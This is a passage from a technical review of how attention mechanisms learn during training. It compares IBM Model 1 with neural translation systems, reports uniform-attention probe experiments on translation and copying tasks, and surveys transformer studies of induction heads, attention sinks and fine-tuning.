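| Source word | cold | tea | juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| kalter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Saft | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After dividing each row by its total, Model 1 gives "tea" a probability of 0.25 as a translation of "kalter" and 0.5 as a translation of "Tee". In the next round, it therefore assigns two thirds of "tea" to "Tee". It still splits "cold" evenly between "kalter" and "Tee", because both give it a probability of 0.5. One round later, "Tee" accounts for more of "tea" and has less probability left for "cold", so 58% of "cold" goes to "kalter". Further rounds increase both shares.

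The neural proxy starts from the same table but subtracts the average of each row instead of dividing by the total. The logit of "kalter" for "cold" initially grows at a rate of 0.67 and that of "Tee" at 0.33, so the proxy immediately favours the right source word for "cold". "Kalter" has this advantage because it is more common and, as in classifiers, gradient descent initially changes the logits of common words faster.

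The two models also differ in that the proxy averages logits and then applies softmax, while Model 1 averages probabilities. Model 1 thus minimises the marginal likelihood loss described earlier, with attention fixed at uniform. If the attention scores were trained under that loss, each would change at a rate equal to Model 1's share for that position minus the position's current attention weight. For "tea", the score of "Tee" would rise at a rate of 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17. Model 1's word alignment therefore gives the direction in which attention would first move under this loss.

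Brown and colleagues trained their models in stages. In Model 2, the chance of a connection also depends on the positions of the two words, and training starts from the translation probabilities that Model 1 learned. They chose this order because Model 2 can settle on different solutions from different starting points. According to the two-stage account, a neural system follows a similar order without anyone arranging it. But Brown and colleagues warn that Models 1 and 2 often align words badly, even when they find good translations for common words.

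### What the probe predicts in translation

Snell and colleagues repeated their classifier experiment on five translation tasks. Multi30k has 29,000 image captions in English and German. IWSLT14 has about 160,000 sentence pairs from German and English versions of TED talks. The other three use 22,000 to 52,000 sentence pairs each from news commentary. For every word in the translation, they compared the source position that a normal system attended to most with the lexical probe of a system trained under uniform attention.

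They also compared two normally trained systems, as before, but judged the second one's progress by BLEU, the standard automatic measure of translation quality. BLEU is based on the shares of a translation's single words, word pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in a human translation. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, on a scale from 0 to 100, and is lowered if the translation is too short. If a system writes "a dog runs across the lawn" and the human version ends in "grass" instead, the shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and BLEU is 76. A wrong word in the middle would lower the score more, because it breaks more of the longer sequences.

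| Task | Agreement of normal attention with uniform-attention probe | Chance | Agreement of normal attention with the same model's probe | BLEU of an equally similar second model | Final BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30k, English to German | 31% | 7% | 49% | 11.4 | 37.9 |
| IWSLT14, German to English | 36% | 7% | 55% | 6.7 | 33.0 |
| News, Italian to Portuguese | 29% | 6% | 52% | 1.3 | 24.7 |
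| News, English to Dutch | 36% | 6% | 60% | 0.9 | 29.4 |
| News, English to Portuguese | 36% | 6% | 65% | 0.7 | 37.0 |

Agreement is four to six times the chance level on every task. The test is strict on Multi30k because the typical source sentence has only 15 pieces, so the top 5% is a single position. Systems that have never learned to attend to anything therefore provide a good deal of information about where a normal system will attend.

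The BLEU comparison looks much worse than the accuracy comparison for classifiers. When a second English-to-Portuguese system has a BLEU of only 0.7, and its translations are useless, it is already as similar to the first system as the probe is. The score is so low partly because the system has to continue from its own earlier mistakes when BLEU is computed, which heavily penalizes a half-trained system. Snell and colleagues prefer token accuracy, the share of next tokens the decoder predicts correctly when given the correct beginning of the translation. At the same level of similarity, the second system's token accuracy is 43% on Multi30k, compared with a final 66%, but only 19% from English to Portuguese, compared with a final 68%.

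Attention in these systems also settles early in training. By the time the second English-to-Portuguese system reaches a BLEU of 4.3, it agrees with the first on more than 65% of positions. Two systems can attend to the same source words long before either can translate, so a low BLEU in the comparison is weak evidence against the probe.

In translation, the uniform-attention probe reaches only 55% to 65% of the agreement that the normal system's own probe reaches. In the classifiers, it reaches 78% to 103%, except on Yelp, where it reaches 50%. Word knowledge from the uniform-attention stage therefore accounts for less of the final attention in translation than in most of the classifiers.

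In translation, the proxy matches the uniform-attention probe in 34% to 42% of cases, well above chance but below the 75% to 82% on the three sets of full-length reviews. Several features of translation could explain the gap. Counts are less reliable for word fragments than for whole words, since the same fragment can occur in unrelated words. A system with uniform attention also receives the same kind of average at every step, so its decoder has to keep track of the sentence without help from attention. The system may rely on the encoder's last state, from which the decoder starts, and leave less information in the states of individual words.

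Rank correlations between normal attention and the uniform-attention probe are only 0.05 to 0.09. These values are not very informative, because at each step most source words are irrelevant and their order is arbitrary. If two rankings of 30 positions always agree on the top one and are otherwise random, their correlation is 0.07.

On their translation tasks, Snell and colleagues tested the reverse direction by removing the word counts, rather than by repeating the test in which only the attention layer can learn.

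### Copying without useful word counts

Copying a sequence is about the simplest translation task. Each input word has exactly one correct translation, itself, and the order stays the same. Snell and colleagues generated inputs that were random permutations of the same 40 words, so every input and every output contains all 40. With n training sequences, each entry of the co-occurrence table is n/40, so a word is no more strongly associated with its own copy than with any of the other 39 words. Each entry equals its row's average, and the first gradient is zero.

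The two-stage account predicts that attention will have trouble here, because no source position has a higher probe than any other. Training failed in some of 20 runs with different random starts. In a control experiment, each input was a random selection of 40 words from a list of 60, in random order, and all 20 runs succeeded. With these inputs, a word's own copy is always in the output, while any other given word is there only 66% of the time (39 of 59 cases).

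The permutation task must be harder because of how training proceeds, not because of a limit on what the model can represent. Such a limit would have made the control task harder, since it has more words and far more possible sequences. Some runs with the same architecture also learned the permutation task, so the model can represent it.

Model 1 would fail completely on the permutations. If it started with equal probabilities, training would never change them, because a dictionary that translates each word into all 40 words with equal probability explains the data exactly as well as the correct dictionary. This dataset is an exception to Brown and colleagues' statement that Model 1 reaches the same solution from any starting values without zeros. An LSTM system has an advantage because its hidden states also reflect word order and its random starting weights make attention slightly uneven.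 If attention happens to be higher at the right positions, the system can learn to associate words with their copies, and these associations then strengthen attention to those positions.

In another version, each input was a permutation of either the words 1 to 40 or the words 41 to 80. Word counts now contain plenty of information, because they show that an input from the first group requires an output from the first group. But all words in an input have equally strong ties to each of its output words, and again some runs failed. For attention to develop, the ties have to differ between positions in the same sentence.

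### Eight attempts at a good start

If random starting weights decide whether training succeeds, training several attention heads at once should help. Snell and colleagues gave the decoder eight heads, each with its own matrix Q and attention weights. The system adds the eight averages before it predicts the next word. One head is enough to copy a sequence, so the extra heads are not needed to represent the solution.

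A head's starting values counted as good if a system with only that head learned to copy permutations. Three kinds of eight-head systems were then trained, each from 20 random seeds. Systems with eight bad heads usually failed. One good head among the eight was enough to make success likely, and systems with eight randomly chosen heads also learned in most runs.

The benefit follows from simple probability. If a single head has a 30% chance of a good start, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. With a 50% chance per head, it is 99.6%. A head with a good start probably also helps the others, because they all share the encoder and the output network. Once the first head has linked words to their copies, the others can use those links.

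Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the extra heads help through their starting values in their string task with two target symbols. This may also be relevant to translation transformers. Snell and colleagues cite an observation that these models reach high accuracy with few heads only if researchers train them with many and then remove the redundant ones.

### When word knowledge is not enough

Another experiment shows that informative co-occurrence counts do not guarantee useful attention. The inputs again contain 40 words from a list of 60, but the system has to output them in a random order that is the same for every input. For example, the first output word might always be the 17th input word. The bags of words are the same as in the copying task, so the co-occurrence table is too. Snell and colleagues found that the uniform-attention probe also behaves identically on both tasks. Yet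 the system always learned to copy within 300 training steps and never learned the fixed reordering.

The free-score rule assumes that attention can move to any position that would lower the loss. In a real system, one matrix has to produce the right weights from the decoder state and the hidden states at every step. Snell and colleagues conclude that LSTMs have a built-in tendency to move attention steadily through the source.

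A plausible reason that copying suits such a system is that an LSTM retains information about recent input. The decoder's latest input is the word it just copied, and the encoder state at the next source position still contains some information about that word, so matching the two moves attention forward by one position. The reordering task has no such match, so the system would have to count its steps and associate each of the 40 steps with a different position.

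Even with completely free attention, the position with the highest probe is not always the best one. The earlier example with three outputs was artificial, but translation has less extreme cases. German "Bank" can mean "bank" or "bench". Suppose it has logits of 3 for "bank", 3 for "bench" and 0 for "loan", while "Kredit" elsewhere in the sentence has 3, 0 and 3. Either word alone gives "bank" a probability of 49%, but equal attention to both gives 69%, because the logits for "bench" and "loan" average to 1.5 while the logit for "bank" stays at 3. Such combinations can arise in many more ways with thousands of possible outputs than in a two-label classifier.

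Snell and colleagues checked how often this matters on Multi30k. They replaced the output network with a linear layer, which makes the loss a convex function of the attention weights. Gradient descent can then find the best weights for each output word without getting stuck in a worse local minimum. The modified system translated as well as the original (38.2 BLEU against 37.9). The position with the largest optimal weight was in the top 5% of the probe in 53% of cases.

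They take this as support for the heuristic, and 53% is far above chance. But in almost half of the cases, the best attention favours a position outside the top of the probe. Some of these cases may not involve errors that cancel, since two positions with nearly equal probes could easily swap places. Still, 53% is too low to call such exceptions rare in translation.

### Why changing attention does more damage

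In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why studies of attention had reached opposite conclusions. They found that replacing the learned attention weights hurts performance much more in translation than in classifying single texts. They argue that attention over a single text works like a gate that lets more or less of each word through.

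A classifier with uniform attention computes the same average as one with weights α_j if its encoder multiplies each hidden state h_j by L·α_j, so the encoder could have learned anything that attention adds. A translation system's encoder would need to multiply each hidden state by L·α_tj, which changes at every step, but it produces only one set of hidden states for the whole sentence.

Earlier results fit this argument. Attention added little accuracy to Yang and colleagues' document classifiers but greatly improved Bahdanau and colleagues' translations.

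Changing the attention weights of a trained system also has different consequences in translation. In a trained classifier, many positions often support the same label, so shuffled weights may still lead to the right answer. If a translation system is about to write "Hund" and attends to "chases" instead of "dog", it receives evidence for a different word. The decoder then has to continue from a wrong word. The loss therefore constrains attention more tightly in translation, which makes it less puzzling that training avoids uniform attention. The two-stage account still helps explain how training finds the right source words and why it sometimes fails.

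### Translation transformers

The transformers that replaced LSTM translation systems have several layers, each with several attention heads. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) explains that this design improves translation but makes it harder to tell which source words matter for a given output word. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that the second-to-last decoder layer gives the best alignments when one averages its heads, though even these are unsatisfactory.

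One problem is that a translation system computes its attention weights before it predicts the next word, whereas an alignment starts from a known word. Zenkel and colleagues added an attention layer that predicts the next word using only information from the encoder. For each known target word, they then adjusted that layer's attention directly by gradient descent to make the word more probable. This applies the rule for free attention scores to a trained model. The resulting alignments were far better than those from ordinary transformer attention, and comparable to those of Giza++, a standard word-alignment program.

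Recent studies of language models also find that only some heads connect source and target words. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system scores each head by how often the source token it attends to most is the correct counterpart of the output token, and keeps the eight highest-scoring heads for each language pair. These heads are concentrated in the later layers. In a diagnostic sample, 17% of attention went to source tokens and 81% went to other parts of the prompt. *Translation Heads* (2026) separates heads that identify the target language from heads that carry the translation itself. Both papers study fully trained models, so neither can show how such heads arise.

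Voita, in *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, follows translation systems through training. The influence of the source sentence on the output first falls, then rises quickly, and then changes little. Given an English sentence about construction work, an early checkpoint repeats the most common German token. Later checkpoints produce common token pairs and longer phrases, and then words related to the source. The translations then become nearly word-for-word, and after that their word order keeps improving, even once BLEU has stopped rising.

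The first gradient of the proxy helps explain why the system initially produces so many common words. Suppose "Tee" occurs in 100 sentence pairs of 25 words per side, and each translation contains "tea" once and "the" twice. The table entry for "Tee" is then 4 for "tea" but 8 for "the", so its logit for "the" initially grows about twice as fast. Other source words become tied to "the" in the same way, so "the" does not draw attention to any one of them. The common pairs and phrases, however, require a decoder that uses the words already written, which the proxy lacks. Training a translation system therefore begins with a stage that classifiers don't have, in which the model learns about the target language.

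We would expect Voita's word-for-word stage if systems learn individual translations before complicated word order. The late improvement in word order also fits the difficulty of the fixed-reordering task. But these observations concern the output and the overall influence of the source, so they do not show whether systems learn a word's translation before they learn to attend to that word.

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on text in nine languages and saved it 200 times during training. The text included no deliberately paired translations. At each checkpoint, they showed the model five translated words as examples and asked it to translate another. For a while it mostly copied. At first it often repeated a word from the examples, but after about 7.5 billion tokens of training text it more often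 repeated the word it was supposed to translate. Correct translations that shared no tokens with the original word appeared only at around 11 billion training tokens. Final accuracy over all word pairs was 32.1%.

This order does not necessarily contradict the two-stage account. The model finds the right place in the prompt before it can translate, but copying is itself a simple form of word knowledge. It only requires tying each token to itself, and ordinary text repeats words often enough to teach this. The model's training also differs too much from that of a translation system to settle the matter.

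None of these studies trains a translation transformer while measuring word knowledge and attention separately, so the two-stage account remains untested in translation. A direct test would train one system with decoder-to-encoder attention fixed at uniform and another with normal attention, then compare their lexical probe results at many checkpoints. The closest recent evidence comes from Han and Ghoshdastidar's task of predicting what followed a symbol's earlier occurrence. As in translation, the right place to attend depends on the current position. In this task too, the output weights separated before attention moved. When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained attention for a single step before training the output weights, attention barely changed, and the later training could not make up for this.

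## What carries over to transformers

Like one-layer classifiers, small transformers tend to form simple associations before their attention changes. But in transformers, the early associations can reflect how common a word is rather than which label it predicts, and some attention patterns depend on how words are arranged. Attention can also start late for a reason unrelated to predictive words.

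### Why attention starts slowly

A classifier with one attention layer computes one set of attention weights per text. In a transformer, every position computes its own set, either over the whole text or, in models that predict the next word, over itself and all earlier positions. With x_i for the vector at position i, one attention head computes

a_ij = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) / √d

Softmax turns these scores into weights α_ij as before, and the head's output at position i is

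z_i = Σ_j α_ij W_V x_j

W_Q, W_K and W_V produce a query, a key and a value for each position, and the value is what the position passes on to others. A 20-word text has 400 attention weights per head, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 57,600 for that text. A residual connection also adds x_i unchanged to the output, so some information bypasses attention. Most transformers have a feed-forward network after each attention layer, which processes each position separately.

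The query and key matrices multiply each other in the attention score, so the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. If both start close to zero, attention changes slowly at first, even if some values already predict the output better than others. The gradient for the value matrix has no such small factor, because the attention weights in it sum to one from the start. A late rise in attention is therefore weak evidence for the two-stage account, which attributes the delay to the model not having learned which words go with which labels, since small starting weights can also cause a delay.

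Most transformers also learn to predict words in large amounts of text, which is called pretraining, before they learn to classify. During pretraining, the "label" is one of thousands of words.

### Detecting two words in the same text

*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which no single word decides the label. A text is positive only if it contains both target words, such as "Bob" and "banana". Every text also contains one common word, such as "the", and the remaining words are random and never repeat in the training set.

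The model has one self-attention layer with a single head, followed by linear layers. Gradient flow trains the query, key and value matrices and one of the linear layers together from random starting values. The model adds up the outputs of all positions, so under uniform attention the sentence score is the plain sum of the words' polarity scores.

| Target words in the text | Share of texts | Label | Sentence score if each target word has 2 and "the" has 0 | Sentence score if "the" has −3 |
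|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | positive | 4 | 1 |
| Only "Bob" | 1/6 | negative | 2 | −1 |
| Only "banana" | 1/6 | negative | 2 | −1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | negative | 0 | −3 |

Word counts alone lead to the wrong answer here. "Bob" and "banana" each occur three times as often in positive texts as in negative ones, while "the" is equally common in both. The first gradient therefore raises the scores of both target words and leaves "the" at zero, so texts with only one target word are misclassified as positive. Unlike in the earlier example with "not", some set of polarity scores does classify these texts correctly. "The" needs a score negative enough to outweigh one target word but not two.

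The errors on the training texts supply this score. Under uniform attention, and leaving out a common factor, the polarity scores grow at the rates

"Bob": r_both/2 − r_Bob/6

"the": r_both/2 − (r_Bob + r_banana + r_neither)/6

where r_both is the remaining error on texts with both words, r_Bob the error on texts with only "Bob", and so on. All errors start at 0.5, which gives rates of 0.17 and 0. Suppose the target words reach 0.5 while "the" is still at 0. The error is then 0.27 on texts with both words, 0.62 on those with one and 0.5 on those with neither. The rate for "Bob" drops to 0.03 and the rate for "the" becomes −0.16.

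Yang and colleagues prove that the score of "the" soon falls faster than either target word's score rises, but more slowly than the two scores rise combined. Texts with both target words therefore get more positive scores, and texts with only one get more negative scores. By the end of this first phase, the model classifies every training text correctly, though attention has barely changed. The loss is still large because the text scores are close to zero.

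In the second phase, the polarity scores keep growing and attention begins to change. The positions of "Bob" and "banana" attend more to each other and less to "the", which agrees with the earlier rule for free attention scores. "Bob" and "banana" occur together only in positive texts, where "banana" supports the correct label. "The" supports the correct label in texts with "Bob" alone, but its negative score counts against it in the positive texts, which dominate the gradient for "Bob".

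In the theorem, attention moves in the expected direction but barely changes. With the required starting values, the product of query and key for "Bob" and "banana" changes by roughly 1/(L²·m^1.5), ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is the length of the text and m is the width of the model. For 10 words and a width of 1,000, that is less than a millionth. Attention therefore stays practically uniform, and the growing polarity scores account for nearly all of the fall in the loss.

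The attention scores changed more visibly in an experiment with larger starting values, 60 training sequences of five words and a width of 128. They stayed flat in the first phase and separated in the second. The loss on sequences with one target word rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. No experiment used natural language, and the assumption that random words never repeat does not hold for most neutral words in real texts.

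### Topics in documents

*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) had earlier found a similar order in masked language modelling, the usual pretraining task for models such as BERT. This task trains a model to restore words that have been hidden or replaced in a document. The paper's artificial data had ten topics of ten words each, and most documents mixed two to four topics.

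The theory covers a one-layer transformer without residual connections and divides training into two stages by assumption. With attention fixed at uniform, the best value matrix makes each word support all words on its own topic. With that matrix fixed, the best attention weights are larger, on average, between words on the same topic. The results describe the best solution at each stage, not the path gradient descent takes to reach it.

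The same order appeared when all the matrices started near zero and were trained together. For the first 400 steps, only the value matrix grew much. Then the query and key matrices grew, while the size of the value matrix levelled off. A four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia showed a similar pattern, with the change at about step 100. But Li and colleagues say the two stages are usually not visible with common default settings. They attribute the order to the small query and key matrices, so these experiments do not show that attention can only be learned after the values become useful. Training the value matrix alone gave a loss only slightly higher than training all the matrices.

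Li and colleagues say that Snell and colleagues assume the two stages without empirical support. This criticism is too harsh, because the uniform-attention experiments described earlier test the assumption directly. Those experiments compare which positions receive attention, whereas the sizes of the matrices show only when attention changes.

For evidence from full-size models, Li and colleagues turned to five pretrained transformers. They sorted words into 100 topics with a statistical topic model and compared attention within and between topics. For the words with the clearest topics, the results were:

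| Model | Average attention to same-topic words, relative to different-topic words |
|---|---|
| BERT | 1.32 |
| ALBERT | 1.33 |
| BART | 1.35 |
| RoBERTa | 1.40 |
| ELECTRA | 2.14 |
| BERT before training | 1.00 |

Pretraining clearly creates this preference, but it is much weaker than in the idealised theory. With BERT's masking rates and ten topics per document, the theorem's formula gives a ratio of at least 5. Topics also explain attention less well than they explain embeddings. In BERT, the word pairs that occurred together most often received 12% to 14% more attention than same-topic pairs, even though their embeddings were less similar. These measurements come from finished models, so they don't show the order of learning.

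### Attention to common words

The early associations need not be useful for telling outputs apart. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen and colleagues train a one-layer transformer to predict the next token in sequences from a simple random process. With probability λ, the next token repeats the current one; otherwise it comes from a fixed distribution in which one token is much more common than the rest. The ideal model would attend to the current token. From very small starting values, training takes a detour:

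1. The embeddings and the output matrix line up along a single direction that reflects token frequencies. Attention stays close to uniform, and the model predicts the overall token frequencies regardless of the input.
2. The query and key matrices grow exponentially, and all tokens attend increasingly to the most common one. Chen and colleagues call this focus.
3. The embeddings of rare tokens shrink, and those tokens attend less to the common one. This is dilution.
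4. Small differences in frequency between the rare tokens push the embeddings in a new direction, which lets the model tell these tokens apart. The cycle then repeats for the next most common token.

The growth rate in the second stage is proportional to λ, so attention would not change if each token were independent of the one before.

The third stage follows from the form of the attention scores. While all embeddings lie along one direction, the score that token i gives token j is η·γ_i·γ_j, where γ is a token's coordinate along that direction and η measures the strength of the query and key matrices. Suppose η = 2, the common token has γ = 2 and the rare ones have γ = 1. A rare token then gives the common token e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as it gives another rare token. If the rare tokens' coordinates shrink to 0.2, the ratio falls to about 2.1, even though η has not changed.

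In Sun and Lu's classifiers, by contrast, common neutral words tend to lose attention. The difference comes from how often each output occurs. When two labels are equally frequent, neutral words form almost no ties to either. In next-token prediction, some outputs are far more frequent than others, so every token first becomes tied to the frequent outputs, and common tokens do so fastest. These ties still form before attention patterns do, but they direct attention to common words instead of informative ones.

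Chen and colleagues confirmed the stages in a simulation with four tokens that made up 75%, 19%, 5% and 1% of the data. Attention to the most common token rose between steps 350 and 550, and the rarer tokens then reduced it. The same small architecture showed similar cycles on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a set of simple stories. On WikiText, for example, the token "continue" attended to whitespace for a while and finally to itself. The proofs and experiments all concern a single layer, so they don't establish whether the cycle occurs in models with many layers and heads.

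### From word counts to context

*Context Staircase* examines what the embeddings learn at each point in training. Yao and colleagues describe a token by a series of statistics. The simplest is how often each label occurs with the token, which is the same kind of count that drives the start of training in a classifier. Each later statistic adds one more token from the context.

Small starting values provably favour the simplest statistic in a feed-forward model without attention. A statistic with k context tokens initially contributes about d^(−kγ) times as much to the embedding gradient as one with none, where d^(−γ) is the standard deviation of the starting values. With d = 256 and γ = 0.75, one context token reduces the contribution about 64-fold and two about 4,000-fold. The difference disappears as the embeddings grow.

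Adding two numbers illustrates the change. Early in training, the embeddings of the numbers form an ordered line, because neighbouring numbers have similar distributions of sums. Later, odd and even numbers also separate. In modular addition, where the sum wraps around like the hours on a clock, every number occurs equally often with every answer. The distribution of answers therefore can't distinguish the numbers, and their early embeddings collapse into nearly the same direction. Models with fixed random embeddings learned faster at first, because those embeddings kept the numbers apart. The trainable embeddings later formed a ring, and the feed-forward model solved the task.

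A model with only attention went through the same sequence on both tasks while giving equal weight to the two numbers. Embeddings can therefore encode information about context even when attention doesn't become selective. However, the attention-only model never solved modular addition, because it lacked the nonlinear layers needed to use the clear structure its embeddings had acquired.

Yao and colleagues also tested a full transformer with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 billion tokens. They took the 200 most frequent tokens and checked whether pairs with similar embeddings also tended to have similar next words. This correlation rose from near zero to an early peak, then fell to a lower, stable level. The early peak supports the idea that a realistic language model learns simple associations first.

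The evidence for the later step is weaker. A probe that used one context token predicted the similarity of unseen tokens' embeddings well for most of training. But Yao and colleagues refitted the probe at each checkpoint, and the statistic it used also contains much of the information in the simpler statistic. The probe's good predictions therefore don't show how much context influenced the embeddings.

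A residual connection also allows early associations to form without attention. In this model, it sends the current token's embedding straight to the output, so the embedding can learn which words usually come next. Each attention layer also passes on label statistics in proportion to the weight a token receives, which is the same feedback as in a one-layer classifier. Traces of these weighted statistics appeared early in training, but the experiment did not test whether attention had begun to favour predictive tokens.

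### Attention based on position

Some useful attention patterns don't depend on which words are predictive. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to predict the next token. An n-gram model uses only the previous n − 1 tokens, so a 4-gram model uses three. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Dursley" appeared earlier, split into tokens starting with "D" and "urs", an induction head that reads "D" again predicts "urs".

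Two attention layers are enough for this. The first attends to the previous position, so each position stores its own token together with the one before it. The second compares the current token with these stored previous tokens and copies the token from the matching position. "Urs" receives attention because it follows an earlier "D". The same mechanism works for a made-up name that never occurred in training, whereas a count of which words predict which outputs could not.

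To study how the mechanism develops, Wang and colleagues give a two-layer transformer two tasks at once. One output should equal the token two places before the current one, a very simple 4-gram rule. The other should equal the output of an induction head. The tokens are random numbers, and simplifications leave only six trainable parameters. Training the first layer on its own makes it attend to the previous position. Training the second layer then goes through four phases:

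1. The loss on the 4-gram task falls by at least 99%, while the loss on the induction task falls by at most 1%.
2. The induction task makes almost no progress.
3. The loss on the induction task drops abruptly.
4. Both losses approach zero.

The wait before the abrupt drop is proportional to L·log(1/σ), where L is the sequence length and σ is the starting value shared by the parameters. Doubling the length doubles the wait, as does reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001. The induction head relies on a product of query and key, which grows very slowly at first because its growth rate is proportional to its current size. The 4-gram rule needs only a preference for certain distances between positions, which a single parameter controls directly. The induction task also makes up a smaller part of the loss in long sequences.

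Part of the two-stage account still applies here. In both heads, the gradient for attention has that head's output weight as a factor, so attention barely changes while that weight is close to zero. However, each head now learns to attend to a position because of its relation to another position, rather than because its word is associated with a label.

The proof applies only to the simplified model, and training one layer at a time fixes part of the order in advance. Wang and colleagues report supporting experiments with transformers trained on natural language. They cite earlier observations that induction heads appear abruptly in transformers and that models learn which token usually follows another before they develop induction heads.

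### How heads divide the work

When a layer has several heads, training also has to make them different from each other. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses this in a single attention layer that averages its heads' outputs. Each input is a sequence of noise vectors, one of which also contains a signal, and the model should return that vector. In one version, the signal has a constant part and a part whose sign varies randomly between sequences.

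All heads first align with the constant part, then separate, some towards the positive version of the second part and others towards the negative one. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, alignment began at about time 1 and separation at about time 10. According to the theory, separation starts later because it requires tiny differences in the heads' starting values to grow, whereas moving all heads together lowers the loss immediately. When a signal has several varying parts, the heads pick up the strongest first. Heads that start on the wrong side sometimes move across later, which leaves a more even split.

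The model has no trainable values, so this order does not test whether word-label ties precede attention. The order's dependence on starting values does fit the earlier copying experiment with eight heads.

Sagitova and colleagues also used images of handwritten digits as signals hidden among noise. Standard softmax heads learned mixtures of digits, while an alternative that normalises the weights across all heads mostly learned one digit per head and made smaller errors. The researchers did not test either method on text.

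### Weight on uninformative tokens

A softmax head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when no token in the text matches its query. Tokens that collect attention without contributing much information are called attention sinks. In language models, a sink can be the first token or a separator that marks the end of a passage.

The rule for free attention scores suggests how a sink can develop. Suppose that, in a positive text, one head attends equally to two words with polarity scores of −2 and −1 and a separator with a score of 0. The head contributes −1 to the sentence score, and training shifts its attention towards the separator, which has the highest score. The separator contains no evidence for the positive label, but attending to it keeps the head from contributing evidence against it. Other heads can then determine the prediction. A large attention weight can therefore mean that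 the head has little useful evidence to contribute.

Sagitova and colleagues show what changes when a head can give less than its full attention. One alternative to softmax, called softmax-1, adds a constant to the denominator. In its simplest form, the weights are

α_j = exp(a_j) / (1 + Σ_k exp(a_k))

If five positions each have an attention score of −3, standard softmax gives them a total weight of 1, whereas softmax-1 gives them a total of 0.20. In the single-signal model, standard softmax cannot reach zero error when the signal can point in opposite directions, because some heads always add noise. Softmax-1 can approach zero error as the signal becomes strong. Learned output weights for each head don't solve the problem, because they cannot change from one text to the next.

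Chen and colleagues' results suggest another possible origin for attention sinks. Their one-layer models attended to whitespace and "the" early in training, but this preference later faded, so it cannot by itself explain a sink that remains in a finished model. Heads in a large model may use both mechanisms, and telling them apart would require following individual heads through pretraining.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

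Researchers usually fine-tune a pretrained transformer for classification by adding a new output layer and training the whole model further on labelled texts. Two conditions of the original account then no longer hold, because when fine-tuning begins, attention is already far from uniform and the hidden states already contain much information about words and their context.

The beginning of fine-tuning still favours the same order. If the new layer computes S = W·h from the hidden state h that represents the text, the slopes of the loss are

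∂loss/∂W = −y·r·h

∂loss/∂h = −y·r·W

If W starts at zero, the first step changes only W, because no gradient reaches the layers below. If W starts at small random values, those layers receive a weak gradient in a random direction. Either way, W begins to link existing features to the labels before the labels can guide attention. These features may describe phrases such as "not good" instead of single words, so a word's label counts are a poorer guide to where attention should move.

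The new layer may also make large changes in attention unnecessary. If the pretrained hidden state already separates favourable from unfavourable reviews, training W can bring the loss close to zero with little change to the other weights, and the remaining error is too small to move attention far. A task that depends on words the pretrained model largely ignores would leave a larger error, and so a stronger gradient for attention.

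None of the transformer studies above tracks attention weights during fine-tuning, and Dhayalkar's experiment with a planted word tracked only saliency. A more direct test would save the model every few steps, record its attention weights and the predictions from individual hidden states, and compare the model with a copy whose query and key matrices stay fixed.
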